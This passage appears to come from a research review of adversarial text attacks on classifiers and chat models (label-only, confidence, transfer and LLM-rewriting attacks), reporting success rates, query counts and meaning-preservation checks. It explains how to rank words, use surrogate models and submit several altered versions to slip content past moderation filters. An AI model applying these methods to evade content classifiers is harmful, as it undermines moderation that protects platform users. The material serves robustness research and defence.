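The minimum that Formento and colleagues set is an angular similarity of 0.84, whereas Guo and colleagues report cosine similarities. Both measures come from the Universal Sentence Encoder, but they put the angle between two texts' vectors on different scales. If c is the cosine of that angle,

angular similarity = 1 − arccos(c) ÷ π

An angular similarity of 0.84 means an angle of 0.16π, whose cosine is about 0.88. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.84 is therefore stricter on the angular scale than on the cosine scale.

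Formento and colleagues don't say whether the similarities they report are cosine or angular. The values must be angular, because two of their sample texts, with similarities of 0.84 and 0.85, count as successes but would fall below the minimum if these were cosines. The table gives all similarities as cosines, but the conversion is only approximate for averages.

| Target | Dataset | Attack | Minimum cosine | Success rate | Average cosine of successes |
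|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | MR | TextHoaxer | none | 90% | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 | MR | LBA | none | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o variant | MR | LBA | none | 72% | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 | Yelp | LBA | none | 63% | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | TextHoaxer | 0.88 | 8% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | SSPAttack | 0.88 | 10% | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 | SST-2 | Confidence attack | 0.88 | 20% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | SST-2 | SSPAttack | 0.88 | 5% | 0.90 |

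On short film reviews, the texts that fooled Llama 2 or the GPT-4o variant had an average similarity below the other study's minimum. An average doesn't show how many individual texts would meet that minimum, but if the similarities were spread evenly around it, fewer than half would, and LBA's 90% success rate on Llama 2 would fall below 45%. On Yelp, LBA's average is at the minimum, so roughly half of its successes might still count.

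Llama 3 is newer than Llama 2, which could also explain the lower success rate, but the GPT-4o results suggest that this isn't the main reason. Label-only attacks with no minimum fooled a GPT-4o model on 72% of short film reviews, while SSPAttack, which had a minimum, managed 5%. This gap is about as wide as the one between the two Llama models, although the two GPT-4o targets may not have been the same.

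The failed attacks also used few queries, as one would expect if the similarity check rejected heavily altered texts before they reached the model. TextHoaxer averaged 171 queries on the film reviews where it fooled Llama 3 but only 25 across all the film reviews, so its failed attacks must have averaged about 11. SSPAttack's averaged about three. SSPAttack took 23 hours to process the film reviews, more than three times as long as TextHoaxer, though it made fewer than half as many queries. It may have spent much of that time generating candidates that the check then rejected.

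Some evidence suggests that the minimum similarity is not the whole explanation. When Jin and colleagues removed TextFooler's similarity constraint, its success rate against BERT on short reviews rose only from 87% to 93%. But removing the constraint might help a random jump more. TextFooler changes about three words per review and checks each one as it goes, whereas a random jump changes words without checking each one and may well change twice as many. TextFooler's check is also looser in practice. At the largest budget in the LBA study, the reviews with which it fooled BERT have an average cosine similarity of 0.85, which is below the minimum that Formento and colleagues applied.

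The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. Formento and colleagues took the label from the points for a whole list of guesses, which may be steadier than a one-word answer. Guo and colleagues let the jump replace more than 30% of the words. Applying a similarity minimum after the attack also makes the attack look somewhat weaker than it would be, because an attacker who knew about the minimum could aim for it. Neither team ran the direct test, which would be to use TextHoaxer on one chat model with and without the minimum and change nothing else.

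An even stricter similarity minimum gives low success rates on BERT as well. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) replaced important words with synonyms and accepted only texts whose cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.95. On AG's News, the attack succeeded on 7.7% of items with GPT-4o mini and 7.4% with OpenChat, an open-weight chat model. Neither model was trained on the task. The attack succeeded on 2.3% of items with a fine-tuned BERT, whereas TextFooler had reached 87% on the same dataset.

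The attack was also weak because it applied the same averaged word ranking to thousands of news items. Gniewkowski and colleagues built that ranking from 100 separate items by measuring how much each word pushes the model towards each topic. This requires the probabilities of the model's answers, so the attack isn't label-only. They also measured similarity with a different encoder, so their 0.95 isn't on quite the same scale as the 0.88 above.

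Their results still allow a useful comparison within one experiment. The prompted models were about three times as easy to fool as BERT on English news, but harder to fool than BERT on Polish Wikipedia articles, where the attack succeeded on at most one of the 358 test texts for either chat model. In one successful attack on a news item about school funding in New York, replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed GPT-4o mini's label from world news to business. Neither label fits the item especially well, so the original classification was probably a close call.

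### Who could use these attacks

LBA needs only a label, so it could in principle work on a moderation filter that runs on a chat model. The confidence attack requires much more. In conference slides, Formento and colleagues say they assume a fixed model with prompts that elicit confidence, a working way to combine the answers, and full control over the input text. Someone posting on a forum controls the post but not the prompt around it, so they can't ask the filter for 20 guesses.

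The confidence attack therefore suits services that already report confidence, such as a medical assistant that gives its confidence in a diagnosis, and chat interfaces where the user writes the whole prompt. Formento and colleagues expect the first kind to become more common because stated confidence helps people decide when to trust a model. For that reason, they don't recommend turning off confidence reporting. They suggest that operators look for users who repeatedly request confidence on nearly identical texts, especially when the confidence is falling.

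An attacker can also target a model's stated confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that altering the input can seriously distort this confidence and often changes the answer as well. This would matter to a service that sends only uncertain cases to a human reviewer, because a confident wrong answer would not be reviewed.

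Attackers who can see more than the label do much better on the same chat models. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that changes single characters instead of words. At each step, it chooses the edit that raises the model's error most, which requires access to the model's scores. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against classifiers built on Llama 2 and Vicuna. Against BERT on news items, it changed fewer than four characters on average. So the low success rates of label-only attacks under a similarity minimum reflect the attacker's limited information as well as the models' robustness.

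Better label-only methods could close part of that gap. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already tested a label-only attack on large language models and concluded that altered texts remain a serious threat to them. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) propose PivotAttack, which drops the random jump. It looks for small groups of words that together keep the prediction the same, then changes those words. It finds them with a multi-armed bandit, a method that divides a limited number of tries among options according to how well each has done so far. PivotAttack has a different starting point from the older attacks, so it can succeed on more or fewer texts than they do, which LBA could not. Liang and colleagues report higher success rates and fewer queries than earlier methods, on large language models as well as older classifiers.

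The rates in this section come mostly from small chat models of 2023 and 2024, and the most capable target is GPT-4o. Formento et al. and Gniewkowski et al. included no labelled examples in their prompts. Adding a few could make a model's answers steadier or more dependent on particular words, so the rates may not hold for prompts with examples.

None of these models reasons at length before answering either. Researchers have begun to include models that do. Promptfoo's catalogue entry *LLM Confidence Deception* lists OpenAI's reasoning model o3 among the targets in a paper on attacks on the confidence that models state. A model that reasons first might work out that "top buttocks" was once "top notch", but it would also have more steps at which an odd word could mislead it.

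## Adversarial texts made for one model and shown to another

An attacker who has a surrogate model can run the whole search on it and send the target only the finished text. That text rarely works with the usual attacks. *TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used BERT-Attack to alter full-length film reviews. The attack succeeded 86% of the time when run directly against a fine-tuned Llama 2. Reviews altered to fool BERT fooled the same Llama 2 only 9% of the time and ChatGPT 13% of the time.

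Attacks designed for transfer do better. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) changed GPT-4.1's label on about half of their short texts with one query each, though they defined success loosely.

### What the attacker saves, and how to count successes

An attacker with a surrogate model still needs hundreds of queries to rank the words of a 709-word article, but can run them on their own machine and send the target only one article. A cap of 50 queries, a price per word or a check for near-identical posts would then hardly matter.

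In exchange, the attacker gets no feedback until the text reaches the target. They can prepare several versions and submit them one at a time. If each version works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k versions works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 13% success rate measured on ChatGPT, an attacker who tries five adversarial versions of a text would have a 50% chance that at least one fools the model, and ten versions would raise that chance to 75%. These are upper estimates, because versions of the same text tend to fail together. For example, if a review states its verdict four times, the model will probably classify all ten versions correctly.

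A transfer rate can change a lot depending on whether the evaluator counts only the texts that fooled the surrogate, and whether they exclude texts the target misclassified before the attack. Suppose an attacker alters 100 reviews and fools the surrogate with 60 of them. The target misclassifies 15 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40. The transfer rate is 25% if the evaluator counts only the 60, and 19% if they count all 100. If the target had also misclassified the original versions of 6 of the 15, excluding those 6 leaves 9 out of 54, or 17%.

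The filtered rate suits an attacker with many texts, since discarding those that fail on the surrogate requires no queries to the target. The unfiltered rate is more relevant to someone trying to get one particular post past a classifier. Counting the target's existing errors as successes is harder to justify, because the attack didn't cause them.

### Transfer among older classifiers

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured transfer among 63 classifiers. Most were recurrent or convolutional networks of one to six layers, but the pool also included BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT. For each classifier, the team attacked 1,000 test texts, picked 500 altered versions that had fooled it, and showed these to the other models. The transfer rates therefore cover only texts that had fooled the model they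 were made for. The team doesn't report whether it excluded texts that the other models had already misclassified in their original form.

The table gives the percentage of news items altered with PWWS that the target misclassified.

| Texts made against | Shown to LSTM | Shown to BiLSTM | Shown to CNN | Shown to BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
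| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts made against the BERT family fooled LSTMs more often (36% of the time) than texts made against an LSTM fooled the BERT family (19%). Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words than the older networks, which often rely on a few keywords. Replacing the keyword that mattered to an LSTM would then leave BERT with plenty of other words to base its classification on.

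They conclude that pretrained models misclassify fewer transferred texts, even if only the word embeddings are pretrained. The results support this for BERT but much less for embeddings. Averaged over all source models, networks misclassified 41.5% of the texts with randomly initialised embeddings, and 41.3% and 41.2% with two common kinds of pretrained embeddings. A third kind lowered the rate only to 38.4%.

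To find which differences between surrogate and target most affect transfer, the team first trained two copies of each model from different random starting points and measured transfer between them. They then changed one feature of the surrogate at a time. On news items, transfer was 29 percentage points lower when the surrogate split text into different units (characters rather than words, for example) than when it was a copy of the target. Transfer was 20 points lower with a different architecture, 9 points lower with different embeddings and 7 points lower with a different number of layers.

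All four losses came from PWWS. With Genetic, the same changes led to losses of 1 to 3 points, so the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. Changing the number of layers caused little loss, but this may not hold when an attacker uses a small surrogate against a large language model with billions more parameters, because the networks tested had at most six layers, apart from the BERT family.

### Word-replacement rules that need no queries

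Yuan and colleagues also looked for replacements that would work on nearly any classifier. They averaged the scores of six models to form an ensemble, then tested it on every allowed synonym swap in the training texts. For each pair of words, they recorded how much the swap moved the ensemble away from the correct class on average. This gave them a ranked list of rules that an attacker can apply to a new text without querying any model.

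In one news item, the rules changed "keep" to "preserve" and "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush", and all 63 classifiers got the topic wrong. The table compares the rules with attacks that query the target directly, and gives the average number of queries per text in brackets. All three methods could change at most 30% of the words.

| Dataset | Target | Rules, no queries | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
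| AG's News | All 63 models | 69.0% | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
| AG's News | BERT | 33.0% | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |
| MR | All 63 models | 87.7% | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
| MR | BERT | 58.3% | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |

On news items, the rules matched PWWS without any queries. The results aren't limited to texts that fooled a surrogate, because the attacker applies the rules to every text without checking. It is again unclear how the team treated texts that the target misclassified before any words were substituted.

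Yuan and colleagues chose the six members of the ensemble using transfer rates to the same pool of models that they later attacked, which gave the rules an advantage. A fairer test is their experiment on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, where they tried the rules on three models that they had not used to find them. The rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for TextFooler, which used about 24 queries.

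The rules seem to transfer because they exploit accidental patterns in shared training data, so they probably work less well on models that were not trained on that data. One rule for negative film reviews replaces "toilet" with "bathroom". Association scores from the training data indicate that "toilet" appeared only in negative reviews and "bathroom" only in positive ones. Any classifier trained on those reviews, including a fine-tuned decoder, could learn this association, but a prompted model has no task training to learn it from.

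### Benchmark texts tried on ChatGPT

A benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts tests example transfer on a large scale. Researchers make the texts once, and others can then test new models on them with one query per text. The best known is AdvGLUE, from 2021, which consists of altered texts from GLUE, a standard set of language tasks. Its machine-made alterations targeted encoder models. They include typos and distracting additions as well as replaced words, and people wrote some of the texts by hand, so an AdvGLUE score does not measure the effect of word substitution alone.

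In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (February 2023), Wang, Hu and colleagues gave 576 AdvGLUE texts to ChatGPT and nine other models without any task training. The texts cover five tasks, one of which is SST-2, the short film reviews. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI and RTE, whether one text follows from another. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for some of the models.

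| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| DeBERTa-large (encoder) | 66.9% | 39.7% | 64.5% | 46.6% | 60.5% |
| BLOOM (176B) | 48.7% | 59.0% | 73.6% | 50.0% | 56.8% |
| text-davinci-003 (GPT-3) | 44.6% | 55.1% | 44.6% | 38.5% | 34.6% |
| ChatGPT | 39.9% | 18.0% | 32.2% | 34.5% | 24.7% |

ChatGPT had the lowest error rate on every task, with accuracies between 60% on film reviews and 82% on question pairs. Wang, Hu and colleagues call these error rates attack success rates, but that term usually covers only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. Each of ChatGPT's error rates corresponds to a whole number of texts out of the full test set, such as 59 of the 148 film reviews, so the count must include texts that ChatGPT would have misclassified in their original form. Wang, Hu and colleagues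 also used the benchmark texts as they were and did not themselves filter for texts that had fooled a particular surrogate.

The DeBERTa result on film reviews is a clear sign of transfer. DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, misclassified 67% of 148 reviews, well above chance. If the altered words had merely made the reviews unclear, it would have been wrong about half the time. The higher error rate suggests that the words pushed DeBERTa towards the opposite answer, as they had pushed the encoders they were made for.

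However, we can learn almost nothing about adversarial texts from BLOOM's results. They are identical on all five tasks to those of GPT-J, which has about one thirtieth as many parameters. Presumably both models gave the same answer to every text, altered or not.

Generative models might be more vulnerable than tests with encoder-made texts suggest. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, introduced AdvGLUE++ for this reason. It adds attacks on models that generate text from left to right, such as the Llama-based model Alpaca, so the surrogate is at least the same kind of model as the target. But AdvGLUE++ also uses a different mix of attacks from AdvGLUE, so a lower score on it wouldn't show that the change of surrogate was responsible.

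All of these scores are dated. The February 2023 version of ChatGPT is several generations old, and the AdvGLUE texts it was tested on had been public since 2021. Later models may well have been trained on them, in which case a high score could reflect memorization as much as robustness.

### Encoder-made and decoder-made texts under the same attack

Li, Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they used BERT-Attack to alter full-length IMDB reviews against each of several source models, then tested the altered reviews on the same target models. Their Llama 2 was a 7-billion-parameter version fine-tuned on the task, and Baichuan is a Chinese open-weight decoder.

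| Target | Texts made against BERT | Texts made against Llama 2 | Texts made against Baichuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 19.8% | 21.7% | 21.2% |
| LSTM | 19.4% | 22.0% | 22.1% |
| BERT | 91.0% (direct attack) | 16.6% | 18.3% |
| Llama 2 | 8.7% | 86.1% (direct attack) | 16.0% |
| Baichuan | 19.6% | 27.2% | 89.3% (direct attack) |
| ChatGPT | 12.6% | 16.2% | 14.8% |

Decoder-made texts transferred slightly better on every target where the comparison is possible. Texts made against Llama 2 fooled ChatGPT 16% of the time, compared with 13% for texts made against BERT. That is a small advantage next to the 70-point gap between direct attack and transfer. The asymmetry of the 2020 study also returns, since Llama-made texts fooled BERT about twice as often as BERT-made texts fooled Llama. (Guo and colleagues also gave GPT-4o texts that LBA had made against BERT, but they did this to check the texts'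 labels.)

The paper doesn't state whether these rates are filtered. They probably aren't, because filtered rates for the direct attacks would be 100% by definition. The paper also doesn't state whether the target's errors on the original reviews were removed. The fine-tuned Llama 2 misclassified about 3% of ordinary IMDB reviews, so those errors, if counted, could account for a third of its 8.7%.

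### Why the rankings differ, and what TF-Attack does about it

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to how the attack ranks words by importance. They masked each word of a sentence in turn, as BERT-Attack does, and compared how much each one mattered to different models. BERT's importance scores had clear peaks at certain words, while Llama's were nearly the same for every word. The two older networks, a CNN and an LSTM, also ranked words differently. An attack on BERT therefore replaces words that may matter little to Llama.

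This fits what Yuan and colleagues saw one generation earlier, when BERT spread its attention over more words than the LSTMs did. The evidence is thin, though, because Li, Chen and colleagues show scores for single sentences and say the pattern holds for others, but don't measure how similar two models' rankings are or test whether similar rankings go with better transfer.

TF-Attack uses ChatGPT, instead of the model under attack, to rank words by importance. In one request, the attacker asks ChatGPT to sort the words of the text into five levels by how much each contributes to the overall sentiment, whereas BERT-Attack needs one query per word. The attacker then replaces all the words in a level together, trying more synonyms for the more important levels, and tests the resulting versions on the source model.

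The attacker tries to keep the text from fitting the source model too closely in two ways. The attacker adds random noise to the measured drop in confidence, so that the search doesn't always stop as soon as the source model is fooled. The attacker also mixes in other kinds of changes, including typos, extra punctuation, neutral filler words, paraphrases and a meaningless user name at the end. One altered film review says that Davis is "charmed of her own crekation" and ends with "@kjdjq2".

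The paper reports transfer as the gain over BERT-Attack. Adding the gains to the rates above gives the following.

| Target | Source | BERT-Attack | TF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | BERT | 8.7% | 50.5% |
| Baichuan | BERT | 19.6% | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT | BERT | 12.6% | 35.0% |
| BERT | Llama 2 | 16.6% | 42.0% |
| Baichuan | Llama 2 | 27.2% | 48.8% |
| ChatGPT | Llama 2 | 16.2% | 38.6% |

TF-Attack more than doubled the rate in five of the six rows and nearly doubled it in the sixth. Texts made against BERT fooled ChatGPT almost as often as texts made against Llama 2, so the choice of attack mattered much more than whether the surrogate was an encoder or a decoder. As before, the rates are probably unfiltered and may include texts whose originals the target already misclassified.

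These results don't show how much of the gain comes from the outside ranking. In a comparison of direct attacks on the fine-tuned Llama 2, BERT-Attack succeeded 84% of the time with its usual ranking and 87% with ChatGPT's levels. With words in random order, it succeeded 75% of the time and changed nearly twice as many words. An outside model can therefore rank words as usefully as the target itself. But that comparison didn't measure transfer, and the typos, paraphrases and user names may have contributed as much to the gains in the table, so the 35% on ChatGPT can't be taken as the transfer rate of word substitution alone.

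The TF-Attack paper reports a direct success rate against Llama 2 on IMDB of 87.7% in one place and 91.8% in another, and its gain over BERT-Attack implies 98.5%. Different settings could explain this, but ten-point gaps between individual table cells are still weak evidence, though most of the gains from transfer are larger than that.

The ranking step needs a capable outside model. Li, Chen and colleagues found that open models of up to 30 billion parameters mostly couldn't follow the sorting instruction, while ChatGPT and Claude could. An attacker in 2024 therefore still needed a commercial service, but it didn't have to be the one under attack.

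### One query per text on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

TF-Attack requires a surrogate model trained for the same task. Wang, Liang and colleagues designed the Textual Dynamic Outputs Attack (TDOA) for an attacker who has only 50 texts and can see which labels the target gives them.

"Dynamic outputs" are answers from a prompted classifier that fall outside the labels it was given. For example, a chat model asked to choose between sadness, joy, love, anger, fear and surprise may answer "happy". A surrogate with a fixed set of classes cannot represent such an answer.

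TDOA avoids this by grouping the answers. The attacker turns each of the 50 texts and its label into vectors, joins the two, and sorts the results into three clusters. Texts labelled joy, love or "happy" would tend to fall in the same cluster. The attacker then trains the surrogate, a network about the size of the smaller BERT, to predict the cluster.

For each text to be altered, the attacker picks the cluster whose average vector is farthest from that of the text and tries to push the surrogate towards it. If P_far is the surrogate's probability for that cluster, the priority of a word w in a sentence S is

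priority(w) = P_far(S without w) − P_far(S)

In the paper's example, "Mike hate this awful food", the farthest cluster starts with a probability of 0.06. Deleting "hate" or "awful" raises this probability most, so the attacker ranks these words first. The attacker replaces "hate" with "abhor", the synonym that raises the probability most, then moves on to "awful". The search stops when the surrogate's answer changes or when the similarity to the original falls to 0.94.

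The attacker submits the text whether or not it fooled the surrogate, and the rates below include both cases. An attacker with one query submits only the best version, while an attacker with five submits the five best and counts a success if any of them works. Emotion contains tweets in six classes, and SST-5 contains film reviews in five, from very negative to very positive. DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and both encoders were fine-tuned on SST-5.

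| Dataset | Target | One query | Five queries | Average similarity (one / five) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | GPT-4o | 40.8% | 63.7% | 0.973 / 0.965 |
| Emotion | GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 75.2% | 0.974 / 0.967 |
| SST-5 | GPT-4o | 32.0% | 56.1% | 0.973 / 0.967 |
| SST-5 | GPT-4.1 | 50.8% | 80.7% | 0.972 / 0.968 |
| SST-5 | DistilBERT | 50.6% | 82.7% | 0.954 / 0.949 |
| SST-5 | RoBERTa | 42.5% | 76.8% | 0.952 / 0.950 |

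GPT-4.1 was as easy to fool on film reviews as the fine-tuned encoders. GPT-4o was harder to fool, although it is older than GPT-4.1.

Wang, Liang and colleagues define success generously, as any change from the label the target gave the original text, even if that label was wrong. An altered text that turns a wrong label into a right one therefore counts as a success. On SST-5, a change from "very positive" to "positive" also counts, though few people would call it a failure of the classifier.

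The confidence attack of Formento and colleagues suggests how much the rules for counting successes matter. When Wang, Liang and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o, it succeeded on 58% of tweets and 56% of film reviews, twice the best rate that Formento and colleagues had reached on two-class film reviews. Formento and colleagues had required a minimum similarity and counted only texts that GPT-4o had classified correctly. TDOA's rates would presumably also fall under those rules. Two older label-only attacks are less useful as a comparison because their figures for GPT-4.1 are identical on both datasets, possibly through a copying error.

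Unstable labels could also inflate the five-query rates, but they can't fully explain them. If each query on GPT-4o had an independent 40.8% chance of success, at least one of five queries would succeed on 93% of tweets. The measured rate is 64%, so some tweets change label easily and others keep the same label under all five versions.

The attacker has already sent the target 50 texts to collect their labels, so the average is 50/m + 1 queries per altered text, where m is the number of altered texts. That is 51 queries for someone with a single post, which is about the cap that Przybyła and colleagues used for TREPAT, and 1.5 for someone with a hundred. Unlike the queries of an ordinary attack, the 50 texts are unaltered and differ from each other, so an operator who looks for runs of near-identical posts wouldn't notice them.

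The surrogate may also have had too little training to guide the attack much. The paper specifies three passes over fifty texts in batches of 32, which gives six updates, very few even for a pretrained network. Much of the success may therefore come from the synonym changes themselves. Random replacements at the same similarity would be the natural control.

Wang, Liang and colleagues compared their surrogate with Claude and report that success fell by about 23 percentage points without the clustering. But Claude doesn't return probabilities, so the version without clustering probably had no proper word ranking. Aiming at the farthest cluster also seems to help, raising the average success rate on tweets from 37% to 46%.

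The similarity scores come from Sentence-T5, a different encoder than the label-only studies used. A score as high as 0.97 therefore doesn't mean that the texts would pass the minimum similarity that Formento and colleagues set.

Operators can weaken these attacks simply by paraphrasing each text before classifying it. When GPT-4o paraphrased tweets first, the success rate of one-query attacks fell from 41% to 21% against GPT-4o and from 50% to 36% against GPT-4.1. On film reviews, the drops were only about six percentage points. Warning the model in the prompt that the text might be adversarial helped less in every case, but it adds almost no cost.

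### Texts rewritten by cooperating language models

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher transfer rates, from 68% to 100%. Instead of searching over words, its method uses four copies of a language model. The first explains why the text received its label, the second turns the explanation into instructions, the third rewrites the text accordingly, and the fourth rates the rewrite's similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If the rewrite fails to fool the source model or scores too low, the process repeats, up to eight times.

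Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B to make adversarial texts, with each model attacking itself. They then ran the texts through small task classifiers, including a BERT model trained on toxic comments.

| Task | Texts that had fooled Llama 3 70B | Texts that had fooled GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Spam, second dataset | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% |
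| Toxic comments | 90.9% | 68.5% |
| Fake news | 100% | 72.0% |

These rates cover only texts that had fooled the source model. The team didn't report excluding texts the classifiers had misclassified before they were altered, but most tasks had few of these. The classifiers had recognised all of the unaltered toxic comments and fake news, and 90% of the spam messages. Even if the 82% includes the remaining 10% of spam, excluding it would lower the rate only to about 80%. Some samples are small, and GPT-4o's figure for SMS spam comes from 51 messages.

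These results are less surprising because the texts were transferred from a large language model to smaller classifiers, the direction the 2020 study had already found easier. The results don't show that a text made for GPT-4o would fool Llama 3, or the reverse. Sultana and colleagues used GPT-4o to attack Llama 3, with success rates from 48% to 93%, but their attack queried Llama 3 in every round, so it isn't example transfer.

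The texts also changed much more than in a word-substitution attack. Those made with GPT-4o had an average cosine similarity to the originals of between 0.46 and 0.65 on the four tasks reported, and for Llama 3 the average fell to 0.10 on hate speech. In one example, a tweet that used an insulting word for a woman and rated her out of ten became "this person is a 6". A classifier that no longer flags the new version as hate speech may be right. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many of the altered comments are less aggressive than the originals, so the 100% for hate speech probably reflects the rewriting more than the classifier.

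They also argue, fairly, that cosine similarity is a poor way to judge such texts. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, two sentences scored 0.82 even though one called a project "a complete success" and the other called it "a complete failure", while a rewritten spam message that kept its purpose and phone number scored 0.29. This is a good reason to distrust the low scores as well as the high ones, but it doesn't justify the hate-speech example.

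The study has no baseline like TextFooler, so it can't show how much better rewriting transfers than word substitution. The closest is PromptAttack, from 2023, which prompts a model to make small edits, such as typos and synonyms, that cause the same model to misclassify the text. In direct attacks on GPT-4o and Llama 3, it succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts, even though Sultana and colleagues had switched off its quality filters, so there were very few altered texts to transfer.

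Rewriting requires fewer queries but more computing. The full method cost about seven cents per text with GPT-4o, and a simpler version, in which one model both plans and writes the changes, cost one and a half cents. At these prices, an attacker could afford to prepare thousands of texts and submit each once.

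## Whether the altered texts keep their original label

An attack counts as successful when the classifier's answer changes, but if the attack has also changed the text's meaning, the new answer may be correct. Volunteers who read short film reviews that LBA had altered to fool BERT gave about 30% of them a different sentiment from the original, compared with about 9% of full-length reviews. Some of the published successes on short texts are therefore probably not classifier errors, though most of those on long reviews seem to be.

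### Edits that change the right answer

BERT-Attack changed the film's date from 1986 to 1987 in a BODEGA claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The Wikipedia evidence still gives 1986, so a classifier that now labels the claim "refuted" is right, but the attack counts as a success.

Przybyła and colleagues sorted 80 altered texts, 20 from each task, into types by how much they differ from the original. The table gives an example of each type and its count in each task.

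| Type of change | Example | News | Propaganda | Fact-checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "homes" becomes "houses" | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Typography | a question mark replaces a comma | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammar | "explain it away" becomes "explained it away" | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | "shared in solidarity" becomes "held in friendship" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Local change in a long text | "east Aleppo" becomes "south Aleppo" | 13 | – | – | 2 |
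| Large change of meaning | "1986 film" becomes "1987 film" | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They treat only the large changes as failed attacks, so they count 66 of the 80 texts (82.5%) as valid. The local changes affect a few minor sentences. The article that names the wrong part of Aleppo is now inaccurate, but it is as partisan as before.

The true share of valid texts is probably lower than 82.5%, because the team chose the 20 texts with the highest BODEGA scores in each task, which favours texts close to their originals. BERT-Attack changed 62% to 90% of the decisions on about 400 texts per task, averaged over the four target models, so the sample covers roughly the highest-scoring 6% to 8% of its successes. All 80 texts came from attacks on the BiLSTM, the easiest model to fool, and a harder target may require heavier edits. The paper doesn't mention a second person checking the categories.

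Even in this favourable sample, 8 of the 20 rumour threads had changed meaning substantially. Przybyła and colleagues explain that replies rarely repeat the first post, so changing a word or two in that post can alter the whole thread. This casts some doubt on the very high success rates against Gemma on rumours, but the doubt is limited because the sample came from the untargeted setting and may include few actual rumours.

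Whether an edit can change a text's correct label also depends on how the label was assigned. In the hyperpartisan news task, the label comes from the outlet, so strictly speaking no edit to an article can make it wrong. In the propaganda task, annotators marked particular wording, and replacing a loaded word with a neutral one could remove what they had marked. None of the 20 propaganda texts had changed meaning to a large degree, but the categories describe general meaning and might not capture the loss of a loaded word.

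### Two linguists compare attacks

To evaluate TREPAT, Przybyła and colleagues asked two linguists to compare 350 pairs of altered texts, covering all four target models, including both sizes of Gemma. Each pair had TREPAT's version of a text and the version from the strongest rival attack for that task and target. The linguists, who weren't told which attack had made which version, chose the one that better preserved the meaning and the one that sounded more natural.

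When linguists had a preference between the two versions in a pair, they judged that TREPAT's preserved the meaning better 64% of the time on propaganda, 66% on fact-checking, 69% on rumours and 75% on news. In one pair, the original sentence said that Sleipnir, the horse of Norse myth, had eight legs. TREPAT changed this to "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number, while BERT-Attack changed it to six legs. TREPAT had a smaller advantage in naturalness, and on fact-checking the linguists found the other attack's version more natural 60% of the time.

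An altered text can also sound natural because its meaning has changed. The instructions to the linguists include a propaganda sentence in which one attack replaced "destroy" with "knock" and the other replaced it with "save", which reads better but reverses the meaning.

Both linguists judged a quarter of the pairs. Where both had a clear preference, they agreed 75% of the time on which edit better preserved the meaning and 63% of the time on which read more naturally. Two people choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the linguists' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect on meaning, but only about a quarter of the way on naturalness.

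We can't determine from this comparison how many of TREPAT's successes are valid. The better version in a pair may still have lost the original meaning, and the linguists were instructed not to assess credibility, which the labels record.

### How readers see word-level attacks

The papers that introduced the attacks often reported checks with favorable results. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the Genetic attack, reports that people classified the altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues argue that asking about similarity is misleading, because two sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word changes the meaning. They instead asked people how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from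 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Ratings averaged 2.70 for texts from Genetic and 3.28 for texts from TextFooler, both well below 4, the point at which people agree that the meaning is intact. In one example, TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, as many readers would. When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the meaning was intact, TextFooler's success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

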